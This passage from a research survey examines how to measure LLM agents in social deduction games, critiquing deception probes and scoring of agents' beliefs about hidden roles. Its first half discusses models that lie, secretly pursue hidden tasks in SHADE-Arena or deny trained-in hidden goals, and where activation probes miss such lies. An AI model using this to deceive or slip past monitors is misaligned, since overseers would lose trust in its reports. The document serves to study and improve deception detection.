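Impostors lie and crewmates almost never do, so a probe could score well by detecting that the speaker is an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their deception label correlates strongly with the impostor role, and their feature tests used the role itself as the label.

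A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two impostors and five crewmates each make ten statements. Crewmates never lie, and the impostors lie in 10 of their 20 statements. A classifier gives every impostor statement 1 and every crewmate statement 0. Each lie outranks the 50 crewmate statements and ties with the impostors' 10 true ones, for an AUROC of (50 + 5)/60 ≈ 0.92. If 18 of the impostors' 20 statements count as deceptive, the AUROC for deception is (50 + 1)/52 ≈ 0.98. These figures are close to the 0.94 and 0.99 that the RepEng probe achieved, even though the classifier uses only the speaker's role. It would score 0.5 on the impostors' statements alone, because it can't separate their lies from their true statements.

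This doesn't prove that the RepEng probe detected roles, and its training texts didn't mention impostors. But "You are an Impostor" is similar in meaning to an instruction to act dishonestly, so a probe trained on such instructions could respond to it. If the prompt names the role, reading only the final statement doesn't solve the problem, because activations at later tokens carry information from earlier ones. The researchers also scored individual tokens. In one sample, the scores of an impostor and a crewmate diverged as the text reached the agent's thoughts and action, which is consistent with the probe detecting deception, but it also responded to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

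A probe that detects a player's role instead of lies would flag an impostor who is telling the truth and miss a crewmate who is lying.

### Crossing the role with the lie

*Telling FIBS* addresses this problem by collecting all four combinations of role and statement. The researchers ran new games in the same sandbox, with players drawn from seven models, and saved single statements from meetings. A Qwen model judged twice whether each public statement contained a falsehood, given what the player knew, and the researchers kept only the statements on which the two verdicts agreed.

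| Speaker | Public statement | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | No falsehood | 1,616 | Ordinary play |
| Crewmate | Falsehood | 1,616 | All written under an added instruction to lie |
| Impostor | No falsehood | 1,616 | 313 from ordinary play, 1,303 written under an added instruction to tell the truth or confess |
| Impostor | Falsehood | 1,616 | Ordinary play |

Half of the lies now come from crewmates and half of the true statements come from impostors, so a classifier that used only the speaker's role would score 0.5.

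Crewmates rarely lie, so ordinary games produced too few examples of crewmate lies. To get more, the researchers replayed real game situations with the same model, told it to assert a specific falsehood, and deleted that instruction from the saved text. They call the results *injected* completions. In one, a crewmate falsely claims to have seen another player use a vent.

Injection removes one shortcut but may introduce another, because a model that lies on instruction may write differently from one that chooses to lie. In the vent example, the crewmate's saved thoughts include a chance to "potentially mislead or deflect suspicion", which is an unusual plan for a crewmate. Some of the probes in *Telling FIBS* use the whole response, including such thoughts.

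Injection alone is a poor predictor of whether a statement is false, because half of the lies and 40% of the true statements are injected. It is much more informative when combined with the speaker's role. A crewmate's statement is false exactly when it is injected, while every injected impostor statement is true. A classifier that labeled only injected crewmate statements and ordinary impostor statements as lies would therefore be right for 6,151 of the 6,464 examples (95%) without checking any claims. A linear probe can't combine two separate signals this way unless the model already represents the combination, for instance as a player acting out of character. The larger probes in the paper could learn to combine them.

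The rest of the dataset makes this shortcut less useful. Among Us supplies only 4% of the dataset's 163,016 examples, which come from 28 sources. In 39,250 examples, the final answer is fixed text such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is true in some conversations and false in others.

Two other games in the dataset offer cleaner comparisons. In Werewolf, the werewolves' side made 1,673 statements without a falsehood, all in ordinary play, so a researcher can compare them with the same side's lies without relying on an instruction to tell the truth. The third game is a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, in which neither role requires deception and no message is injected. It has 3,477 messages with a falsehood and the same number without. Sellers wrote 77% of the messages with a falsehood and 43% of the others, so a classifier given only the role would reach about 0.67.

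*Telling FIBS* trains its probes on these games, but its main results come from other tasks. Those results don't show how well a probe recognises lying crewmates or truthful impostors. A single score for all the data wouldn't show this either, since a probe could do well on lying impostors and badly on lying crewmates.

### Misleading truths and honest mistakes

Milkowski and Weninger found that most deception was equivocation rather than falsehood. *Telling FIBS* excludes Among Us statements that its judge found misleading but not false, and its general labelling rules count a technically true answer as truthful. In one example, an impostor that has just killed Red plans in its private thoughts to say something misleading. It then suggests discussing who was in which room, and the dataset labels this as containing no falsehood. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would miss much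 of the impostors' deception.

Some vague talk counts as lying under these rules. If a killer says it is confused about what happened, but its private thoughts show that it isn't, the statement is false because it misrepresents the killer's state of mind.

A probe for all deception would need labels for intent, which are harder to get right. When Milkowski and Weninger had Gemini and ChatGPT each label types of deception, the two models agreed on only 64% of utterances.

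Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they are false without being lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentional, but they described it to GPT-4o-mini as "purely about factual correctness, not strategy". A confused crewmate who names the wrong room could therefore count as a liar, and the AUROC of 0.94 doesn't show whether the probe can distinguish lies from mistakes.

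On TruthfulQA, probes trained on dishonesty failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones when the model had not been told to be dishonest. The researchers suspected that the model was trying to be truthful even with a false answer in its context. To check, they gave it the beginnings of false answers and let it continue. Given the start of a false answer that crossed eyes will get stuck, the model wrote instead that they will get tired and sore. This suggests that the probes respond to an intention to deceive, which should help distinguish lies from honest mistakes. It also casts more doubt on injected lies as training data, since a model may not process a lie written for it as its own.

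*Telling FIBS* treats a statement that contradicts the player's own context as a knowing falsehood. That is reasonable for a model that reads its context reliably, but a weak model may have misread the log. A good test would compare the same false accusation made by a villager and by a Mafia member. The probe should give a high score only to the Mafia member's accusation.

### Other models and other games

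Since a probe works only on the model it was fitted to, *Telling FIBS* fitted new probes for each of nine models and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools and may secretly pursue a second goal. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript. They scored the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then subtracted the "Yes" score from the "No" score. If a probe gives 0.8 to "No" and 0.3 to "Yes", the result is 0.5. This removes any tendency the probe has to score everything in that context high or low. In a game, a researcher could ask the question in a copy of the agent's context and then discard the copy.

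The method works much better on large models. When 1% of innocent steps were wrongly flagged, the best probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught 14% of the steps after a hidden task began, compared with 73% on Qwen3.5-397B. More flexible probes that read many tokens and layers helped most on Kimi K3, where they reached an AUROC of 0.98, versus 0.89 for linear probes.

The closest test to a Mafia member denying its role used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied both its own goal and a goal it didn't have, so similar denials could be true or false. Probes distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, about 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. This is strong evidence that the probes can detect more than contradictions in the text. But asking the models whether they had been truthful, and using the probabilities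 they gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for one of the flexible probes that read many tokens and layers. A private question may therefore detect some lies without access to activations if the provider returns token probabilities.

One of the eight models had a hidden goal only when its prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. It denied the goal to both enterprise and free users, but the probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise users and 0.75 for free users. The researchers suggest that when the model serves free users, it doesn't believe it has the goal. A role prompt in a game might likewise change what a model treats as true about itself, which matters because a probe can only detect a lie if the model represents the statement as false.

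*Telling FIBS* cites *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and *Caught in the Act* (2025) as evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. To count these directions, *Caught in the Act* repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction the probe uses from the activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether detection needs more flexible probes, including one that multiplies pairs of features.

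A probe that works in Among Us may therefore fail in Mafia, where there are no rooms or tasks to lie about and most false claims are about roles and suspicions. A researcher can test this by leaving all Mafia games out of the training data, then measuring how often the probe flags each team's true statements and false statements in those games.

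## Scoring beliefs against the hidden truth of the game

The game engine records every player's role, so a program can grade an agent's beliefs, whether they were measured through private questions or activations. Whether 48% accuracy is good depends on what an agent would score by guessing, which depends on how many players are alive, how many of them are Mafia, and which answers the study leaves out.

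### Accuracy, recall and "Unknown" answers

*Accuracy* is the share of an agent's role guesses that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the actual Mafia whom the agent names as Mafia. In a seven-player game, a villager must guess the roles of two Mafia, one Doctor and three other villagers. Calling everyone "Villager" gives 50% accuracy but zero recall, while calling everyone "Mafia" gives 100% recall but only 33% accuracy, so a study needs to report both.

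Karpov's accuracy figures leave out answers of "Unknown", while his recall figures count them as misses. In round 0, agents on the town's side answered "Unknown" 74.9% of the time, and their recall was 5.4%. Naming two of the six other players at random would give a recall of 33.3%, but the agents declined to guess most of the time, so their lower recall doesn't mean that they reasoned worse than chance.

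When they did guess, they were right 47.6% of the time. Karpov estimates chance at 41.3% by shuffling the roles of the living players. The difference may not reflect insight, because an agent that answers only when its guess is "Villager" would be right 50% of the time as a villager and 67% of the time as the Doctor without knowing anything. To rule this out, a researcher can keep each agent's guesses fixed, shuffle the true roles many times, and see how often the real score beats the shuffled ones.

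Including players who already know the answer can also inflate an accuracy score. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports that its Werewolf agents' top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but notes that werewolves raise this rate because they know their teammates. In a separate set of games where only the good side used the belief system, the rate was 49.3%.

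### Grading probabilities

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between an agent's probabilities and the truth:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability the agent gives to player *j* being Mafia, *y*ⱼ is 1 if player *j* is Mafia and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of other players. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

A villager with no evidence should give each of the six others a 1/3 probability of being Mafia. The squared error of this forecast is (1/3 − 1)² ≈ 0.444 for each of the two Mafia and (1/3)² ≈ 0.111 for each of the four innocent players, so its average score is (2 × 0.444 + 4 × 0.111) / 6 ≈ 0.222. An agent has to score below 0.222 to show that it has learned anything.

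The score penalizes confident accusations heavily when they are wrong. A report of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the player is Mafia and 0.64 if the player is innocent. Suppose a villager gives Casey 0.8 and divides the remaining 1.2 equally among the other five players, at 0.24 each. The mean squared error over all six is 0.141 if Casey is Mafia and 0.328 if not. This forecast beats the flat forecast on average only if such accusations are right more than 57% of the time.

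The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an agent believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, its expected cost for that player is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Many simpler measures don't have this property. If a researcher used the plain difference between forecast and truth without squaring it, a villager who believed 1/3 would do best to report 0.

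The *log score*, which Sarkar and colleagues used as a training penalty, is −ln of the probability the agent gave to what turned out to be true. Like the Brier score, it rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. If an agent gives an innocent player a 0.8 probability of guilt, the log score is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. At 0.99 it is 4.61, while the Brier score rises only from 0.64 to 0.98. At 1 the log score is infinite. Language models often answer 0% or 100%, so researchers have to cap the probabilities, for example at 1% and 99%, and the choice of cap can determine which model scores best.

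An agent can do better than chance on the Brier score but worse than chance on the log score. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged 20 statements and had a Brier score of 0.18 and a log score of 1.04. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, where lower is better on both. A few very confident errors would produce this pattern.

### A moving baseline

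The flat forecast changes as players leave the game. If *k* of the *n* other living players are Mafia, it gives each of them a *k*/*n* probability of being Mafia and has an expected Brier score of (*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*).

Suppose two players leave a seven-player game. If both were innocent, two of the four other players a surviving villager faces are Mafia, and the flat forecast scores 0.25. If one of the two who left was Mafia, only one of those four is Mafia, and the flat forecast scores 0.1875. An agent whose score stays at 0.20 is therefore 10% better than the flat forecast at the start, 20% better in the first case and 7% worse in the second.

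An average over all rounds mixes easy and hard questions. Karpov's engine reveals the role of each eliminated player, which makes later questions easier even for an agent that ignores the discussion. A researcher can correct for this by computing the flat forecast separately at each point and reporting the agent's percentage improvement over it.

### Calibration in MafiaScope

An agent is *calibrated* if it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*,

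ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) |*a*_b − *c*_b|,

where bin *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* answers, with accuracy *a*_b and average confidence *c*_b. If half of the answers have 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half have 50% for both, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Karpov's July 2026 preprint covers 32 games played by DeepSeek's model. It reports a calibration error of 0.168 (95% interval 0.130 to 0.203) and a Brier score of 0.283 for the agents' role guesses. Leaving out four answers with confidence below 20, the guesses divide as follows:

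| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 360 | 46.4% |
| 40–59 | 2,320 | 43.0% |
| 60–79 | 3,338 | 46.0% |
| 80–99 | 994 | 54.6% |

The Brier score here grades the agent's confidence that its guess is right ("Casey: Villager, 70"), so the baseline of 0.222 doesn't apply. An agent that said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than 0.283.

The table also shows why the score is so poor. About 46% of the guesses were correct, so an agent that always stated 46% confidence would score 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.249. Grouping the answers by stated confidence improves on that by only about 0.001, because accuracy hardly differs between the bins. Overconfidence then adds about 0.035 to the score. A researcher could correct this by lowering all the stated confidence levels, but they would still be almost useless for judging which guesses to trust.

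Calibration error alone doesn't show whether an agent can identify the Mafia. An agent that always gives every player the same probability of being Mafia, equal to the base rate, is perfectly calibrated over many games, even though its forecasts don't distinguish between players. A study should therefore report the Brier score as well.

A later version of Karpov's paper reports 722 high-confidence answers with a mean confidence of 89.6% and an accuracy of 61.4%, a gap of 28 points, compared with about 30 points in the preprint's top bin. We shouldn't pool the two sets of numbers, but in both, the agents' most confident answers were much less accurate than their stated confidence. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* also found that mean confidence exceeded accuracy in all four of its scenarios, so overconfidence isn't specific to Mafia.

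### When a good belief is wrong

Grading a single belief against the truth can give a well-reasoned belief a low score and a lucky guess a high one. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example from Avalon, a game in which players send small parties on quests and hidden Evil players can make the quests fail. Two of the five players are Evil, and each Evil player in a party has a 70% chance of making its quest fail. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and then Carol and Dave's quest fails.

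There are ten possible Evil pairs, but both parties could fail only if each contained an Evil player. That leaves Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, or Bob and Dave. Each pair would produce the two failures with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so all four are equally likely. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave therefore each have a 50% chance of being Evil, and Eve cannot be Evil.

These probabilities are the *Bayesian posterior*, which follows from the starting probabilities and the evidence by Bayes' rule:

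P(pair | evidence) ∝ P(pair) × P(evidence | pair).

Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work out that Eve must be innocent. In the paper's sample answer, a model gives each of the five players a 50% chance of being Evil, for an expected total of 2.5 Evil players.

Suppose that Alice and Carol are Evil. The posterior has a Brier score of 0.2, while an agent that names Alice and Carol with certainty, for no good reason, scores a perfect 0. Over the four equally likely cases, the overconfident agent would average 0.4 and the posterior would still score 0.2. Scores against the truth can rank agents over many games, but they can't show whether a villager's suspicion of Casey was reasonable at the time. To judge that, a researcher has to compare the suspicion with the posterior.

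### What a posterior assumes about the players

The Avalon puzzle has an exact answer only because it states how often Evil players make a quest fail. In a real game, a researcher has to estimate how people or models behave in each role, and the posterior can depend heavily on that estimate.

Defending a player who turns out to be Mafia can be evidence for or against the defender being Mafia, depending on whether Mafia members defend their partners more or less often than innocent players do. Suppose Logan defended Casey, the town then voted Casey out, and Casey turned out to be Mafia. A villager now faces five other players, one of whom is Mafia, so the probability that Logan is Mafia starts at 20%. If Mafia members defend their partners 60% of the time and innocent players defend Casey 20% of the time, that probability rises to 43%. If Mafia members defend their partners only 10% of the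 time, it falls to 11%.

Rahimirad and colleagues estimate this behaviour from data. Their model of six-player Avalon is a *factor graph*, a network that links unknown quantities to the rules and evidence that constrain them. The unknowns are the players' roles, and one factor requires exactly two players to be Evil. For each player, another factor uses a small neural network to estimate the probability that the player is Evil from the parties, votes and quest results so far. The researchers trained this network on more than 100,000 logged games, without any dialogue.

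The researchers use the same network for every player and rotate the seats so that the player in question always comes first. The model therefore treats everyone as the average player in the logs and can't adjust for a particular agent that lies unusually often. Language-model agents may also play differently from the logged players. Scoring against a posterior based on the wrong habits would then penalize an agent whose understanding of its opponents was more accurate than the graph's model of them.

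To take account of the discussion, a language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this judgement into a starting probability slightly above or below 50%. This makes the reference partly circular, because it measures one language model's reading of the chat against another's. Using the chat can also make the reference worse. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, giving the chat more weight reduced performance from 0.89 to 0.76, while with the 405-billion-parameter version it stayed at about 0.89.

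The graph's output also differs slightly from a true posterior. Rahimirad and colleagues use an algorithm that compares only the most probable assignment of roles in which a player is Evil with the most probable one in which the player is Good, whereas a posterior adds up all the assignments of each kind. Suppose a Good player gives each of the four possible Evil pairs that include Casey a probability of 1/6, and each of the six other pairs 1/18. Adding them up gives Casey a 67% chance of being Evil and each of the other four players 33%. Comparing only the most probable assignments gives Casey 75% and each of the others 50%. These total 275%, but the total should be 200% because exactly two players are Evil.

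This matters less for playing the game. The graph-based agent's teams won 75% of their games against other agents and 67% against human Evil players. But to score beliefs, a researcher should do the full sum, which is easy with only ten pairs to check. For games with vague or dishonest speech, it would also help to compute several posteriors under different assumptions about the players and treat a belief as unreasonable only if it falls outside all of them.

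### Scoring beliefs about other players' beliefs

Karpov grades second-order beliefs against the other player's private answers. His main rule is that Casey suspects Logan if Casey calls Logan Mafia with a confidence of at least 50. He leaves out pairs of Mafia partners, who already know each other's roles.

In the July preprint, agents predicted suspicion 1.53 times as often as the other players reported it (95% interval 1.44 to 1.64, from 15,638 pairs of answers). The later version gives a ratio of 2.63. Karpov compares the effect to the human tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us.

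The ratio depends on the confidence threshold. If Casey says "Logan: Mafia, 60", this counts as suspicion at a threshold of 50 but not at 70. In the preprint, the ratio is 1.32 at a threshold of 30 and 3.05 at 70. Changing the scoring rule could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the two versions, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that agents became worse at judging suspicion.

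The ratio compares two reports, neither of which is the truth. If Casey suspects Logan but answers cautiously, Logan's correct prediction counts as an error. The ratio also compares only totals. If Logan predicts that Casey suspects him and Drew doesn't, but in fact Drew does and Casey doesn't, the ratio is exactly 1 although both predictions are wrong.

Agreement on individual pairs is a better test of whether agents understand each other, and the preprint's result on it is weak. At the main threshold, predictions matched the other player's report 54.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for always giving the most common answer. At a threshold of 30 this advantage almost disappeared, and at 70 the predictions did worse than always giving the most common answer (70.3% against 78.1%).

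Innocent agents overpredicted suspicion more than the Mafia did, with a ratio of 1.84 against 1.08, although the Mafia might be expected to worry about it most. The Mafia know everyone's team, which changes what they read before answering. When Karpov compared only agents that were confident about the other player's role, the gap narrowed only slightly, to 1.95 for innocent agents and 1.24 for the Mafia.

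### Hidden royalty in chess

A game without conversation allows a stricter test of calibration. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. The first transfer can happen on a player's fourth turn, and later ones after 15 more moves. The program logs every transfer, so Joshi can check which piece was royal at any point.

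On each turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave its move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal in a single response, so each could have influenced the other. Over two batches totalling 80 games, it captured 62 pieces that it had given a more than 50% probability of being royal, but only one of them was. At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for a guess that gave every living enemy piece the same probability. The ratio between the two scores was almost the same in both batches.

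This is a striking failure, but scoring only captures exaggerates it. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, so captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs. A correct capture also ends the game, which means each game can contain at most one success but any number of failures.

Joshi also scored every piece the model named on every turn with a readable answer, except in the opening moves, when the rules fix who is royal. The model still did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. Selection can't explain this result, although the gap was much larger at captures.

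The task may also be close to impossible. The opponent was a simple program that transferred royal status at nearly random times, and even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the uniform guess. We can't blame the model for failing to find the royal piece, but it was overconfident compared with the posterior, because the evidence justified spreading its probability over many pieces.

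Other models did better on high-confidence captures, ranging from 2 correct out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to rank the models between the extremes. Flash-Lite may also be an unusually bad case, since it was the worst calibrated of 15 models in a separate benchmark cited by Joshi.

Joshi's study also shows why researchers should test their questions inside real games. Flash-Lite's responses were well formed 89.3% of the time for isolated positions and 60.9% of the time during games. For a second model, the share fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These figures measure whether the program could read the response, not whether the belief was correct. Unreadable answers can also distort measured accuracy, because they aren't spread evenly across a game. Flash-Lite's share of readable responses fell from 85.6% in its first 25 turns to 47.8% in the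 next 25, so an average over all readable answers mostly describes the early game.

### When win rates and belief scores disagree

In one of Joshi's games, the model gave one piece a 70% chance of being royal, another 20%, and a third no chance. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won despite having ruled it out.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) compares wins with beliefs on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models from seven families. In 1,920 games a model played against copies of itself, and in the other 6,798 two different models played the two sides. Before and after each discussion, every living agent gives the probability that each other player is an impostor. Mirakhor reports detection skill as 1 minus the Brier score.

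Mirakhor describes detection as solved, and the averages look high, at 0.75 to 0.88 depending on the type of game. They look less impressive beside the flat forecast. The last column below gives its Brier score when one crewmate has died, which is a typical point for a meeting:

| Players at the start | Crewmates' win rate | Crewmates' Brier score | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 93.5% | 0.129 | 0.222 |
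| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 92.3% | 0.117 | 0.188 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 45.6% | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 65.2% | 0.224 | 0.240 |

In games with one impostor, crewmates' probabilities are clearly better than a flat forecast, which uses no information about who the impostor is. In games with two, they are barely better. By this measure, crewmates detect impostors much worse when there are two, although Mirakhor argues that they don't and attributes the lower win rates to the impostors' teamwork.

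The benchmark's calibration figures need the same care. In games between different models, Mirakhor reports calibration errors of only 0.005 to 0.018 for stated probabilities and concludes that the agents' reports are faithful. But only 2% to 6% of the players being judged in the same results were impostors. At least one in five of a crewmate's living opponents must be an impostor in these games, so the data probably contain many extra entries for non-impostors. With so few impostors in the data, an agent that always answered 0 would have an error of only 0.02 to 0.06. When models played against themselves, the pooled error was 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for probabilities read from the "Yes" and "No" tokens.

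Models with better detection skill tend to win more as crewmates, but the two rankings differ. Across 20 models in games against other models, detection skill had a correlation of 0.81 with a rating based on win rates, but only 0.44 and 0.48 with two standard rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill. In games against copies of itself, the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini had the second-best detection skill of all 21 models, yet eleven models won more often as crewmates. A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output tied for third in wins but came fourteenth in detection.

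The difference is larger for impostors. Mirakhor measures deception by how much the crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor falls during a discussion. If three crewmates give an impostor 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 before the discussion and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 after it, the impostor scores +0.1. In games against other models, impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with this measure, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.10 to 0.42), and at 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. An impostor can win by killing quickly and staying alive until time runs out, so a leaderboard of wins is a poor guide to which models deceive well.

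In games against copies of themselves, all 21 models had negative average deception scores, from −0.167 to −0.005, meaning that crewmates suspected impostors more after the discussion than before it. These scores don't establish Mirakhor's conclusion that the impostors won without deceiving anyone, because discussion also brings out evidence from other players, and suspicion might have risen further if the impostor had said nothing. To measure the effect of the impostor's own words, a researcher would have to replay the same meeting with the impostor silent.

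The benchmark also makes lying unusually hard. Its simulator uses its logs to check players' claims about where they were, and can mark a claim as a lie in the listeners' prompts. The same models might deceive much more successfully in Mafia, where no program checks what they say.

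## Measuring how beliefs change from one message to the next

Scoring an agent's beliefs at one moment doesn't show how it arrived at them. A villager who correctly suspects Casey in round 2 may have weighed every message, or settled on Casey during introductions and ignored everything since. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a *belief trajectory*, which is one agent's answers to the same question at successive points in a game.

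### Lining up answers with events

Karpov's MafiaScope questions agents after every public message, so an agent's context gains only one message between consecutive answers. If the question stays the same, any difference between the two answers comes from that message or from sampling randomness. When a study questions agents only on their own turns, each player in a six-player discussion reads five other messages between answers, and researchers can't tell from the answers which of those messages mattered.

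Researchers have to collect the answers during the game, because models are poor at reconstructing earlier beliefs. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six models on conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. The models were much better at identifying the speaker's new belief than the earlier one. An agent asked to recall its own earlier suspicions faces a harder task, because its private answers never entered its context.

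Missing answers also make belief change harder to measure. In Karpov's 32-game case study, the parser could read 68% of the answers. If failures were independent, only about 46% of consecutive pairs would be complete (0.68²), and a measure that needs answers from six agents at two points would be complete about 1% of the time (0.68¹²). Filling a gap with the agent's previous answer makes the agent look more stable than it was, so dropping incomplete pairs is safer. Karpov does this in a later version of the paper, where 361 of the 672 recorded games yielded a total of 1,422 complete group comparisons.

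Eliminations also interrupt a trajectory. When Alex leaves the game, every agent that ranked Alex first has to name someone else, regardless of the latest message. Karpov's group comparisons therefore cover only consecutive discussion messages in the same round, with the same players alive.

### Measuring change in one agent and in a group

The *flip rate* is the share of consecutive answers between which an agent's top suspect changes. *Suspicion volatility* is the average size of the change in an agent's suspicion. If *s*ₜ(*j*) is its suspicion of player *j* after message *t*, volatility is the average of

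|*s*ₜ(*j*) − *s*ₜ₋₁(*j*)|

over players and messages. The two can disagree. An agent that moves Casey from 51% to 49% and Logan from 49% to 51% has flipped, although its beliefs have hardly changed. An agent that lowers Casey from 90% to 60% may not have flipped at all.

For a whole group, Karpov counts how many agents rank each player first. Let *q*ₜ(*j*) be the share of agents whose top suspect is *j* after message *t*. The shift in group suspicion is

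*D*ₜ = ½ Σⱼ |*q*ₜ(*j*) − *q*ₜ₋₁(*j*)|.

The factor of one half is needed because an agent that switches suspects lowers one player's total and raises another's. *D* is 0 when the totals stay the same and 1 when every agent switches to a player whom nobody had ranked first.

In one of Karpov's games, six players were alive in round 1 when Logan criticised Gray's interpretation of the first night. The top suspects changed as follows:

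| Top suspect | Agents before Logan's message | Agents after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Gray | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Casey | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Logan | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The changes add up to 8 when we ignore their signs, so *D* = ½ × 8/6 = 4/6. Four of the six agents switched suspects, the fewest that could produce this shift. In other cases, *D* can be smaller than the share of agents who switched. If one agent moves from Alex to Gray, another moves from Gray to Alex, and no one else switches, *D* is 0 even though two agents changed their minds. Karpov therefore also records the number of switches.

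Finley spoke next and repeated the criticism. Two more agents switched, and now five of the six ranked Gray first, all except Gray, since an agent can't rank itself. The group went on to vote Gray out. Logan and Finley were the two Mafia, so the group had moved quickly towards a wrong answer. *D* measures only how far suspicion moved, so a researcher has to check the direction separately against the true roles.

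The same episode shows how much the measured change in belief depends on the question. After Finley's message, Bailey's top suspect changed from Logan to Gray. But when MafiaScope asked Bailey for each player's role, Bailey still called Gray a Villager, and its confidence fell only from 80 to 75. A researcher who chooses between the suspect ranking and the role answers after seeing the results can make Bailey look persuadable or stubborn.

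Sorting messages by *D* is a good way to find episodes worth reading in a large collection of games, but it favours sudden changes. If a town suspects the wrong player from the first message to the last, *D* is 0 throughout, and a researcher using this method would miss the game.

### Separating real flips from noise

In Karpov's July 2026 preprint, agents changed their top suspect between consecutive rankings 48.7% of the time, and 51.6% of these flips returned to a suspect the agent had earlier abandoned. An agent whose beliefs haven't changed will still flip as often as two answers to the same question at the same point disagree, so the flip rate is evidence that new messages change beliefs only if it is higher than this rate of disagreement. In the later version of the paper, repeated answers at nine saved points disagreed 46.7% of the time.

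The floor is therefore almost as high as the flip rate. The agent in the earlier example, which names its favourite suspect 70% of the time and three other players 10% each, flips 48% of the time without changing its mind. When its favourite changes, it flips 84% of the time. This agent would produce a flip rate of 48.7% if it changed its mind after only about 2% of messages. Noise would also produce returns to an abandoned suspect, because an agent that picks at random from a few names will soon repeat one.

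This comparison overstates the noise in some parts of the game. Repeated answers disagreed only during introductions and nights, when agents had little new information, and always agreed at the two voting points and the one discussion point. Flips during discussion may therefore mostly be real changes in belief, but one saved point is far too few to establish that. A study needs a separate noise floor for each phase, measured on the same model with the same question.

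To check whether a flip is more than random variation, a researcher can ask the question several times before and after the message. Suppose all five answers before the message name Casey and all five after it name Logan. If the message had no effect, all 252 ways to divide the ten answers into a before group and an after group would be equally likely. Only 2 of them separate the names completely, so the probability of such a split is 0.8%. With three answers on each side, the probability is 2 in 20, or 10%, which is weak evidence. A researcher who checks every message in a long game will find some complete splits by chance and needs a stricter threshold.

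### Why agents can seem to learn more than they do

Agents' answers about roles improve a great deal over a game. Karpov's later version reports town agents' recall of the Mafia for three batches:

| Batch | Games | "Unknown" answers in round 0 | Recall in round 2 | Games with answers in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Russian | 30 | 91.6% | 62.5% | 20 |
| DeepSeek, mixed | 10 | 75.1% | 65.4% | 5 |
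| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 97.6% | 30.1% | 49 |

In the first batch, recall rose by 61 points from 1.5% in round 0. Much of this rise comes from agents starting to answer at all.

Revealed roles and a shrinking list of suspects add to the rise. Naming two players at random finds, on average, a third of the Mafia at the start, but half once two innocent players have died. In round 2, the DeepSeek agents beat random naming, but by 12 to 15 points rather than 61. GPT-4o-mini did worse than random naming, perhaps because it still often answered "Unknown".

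The games and players in the average also change between rounds. A third of the games in the first batch have no answers in round 2. If the towns that read the discussion badly tend to lose early, the average rises even though no agent has improved. Deaths can also lower the average, because the Mafia have a reason to kill the villagers who suspect them. A fair comparison follows the same agents in the same games from start to finish.

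Chained questions also produce apparent learning, through their anchoring effect. To measure how much the agents learned from the discussion itself, a researcher can question a copy whose context lists the deaths, votes and revealed roles but omits everything the players said.

### Comparing each change with Bayes' rule

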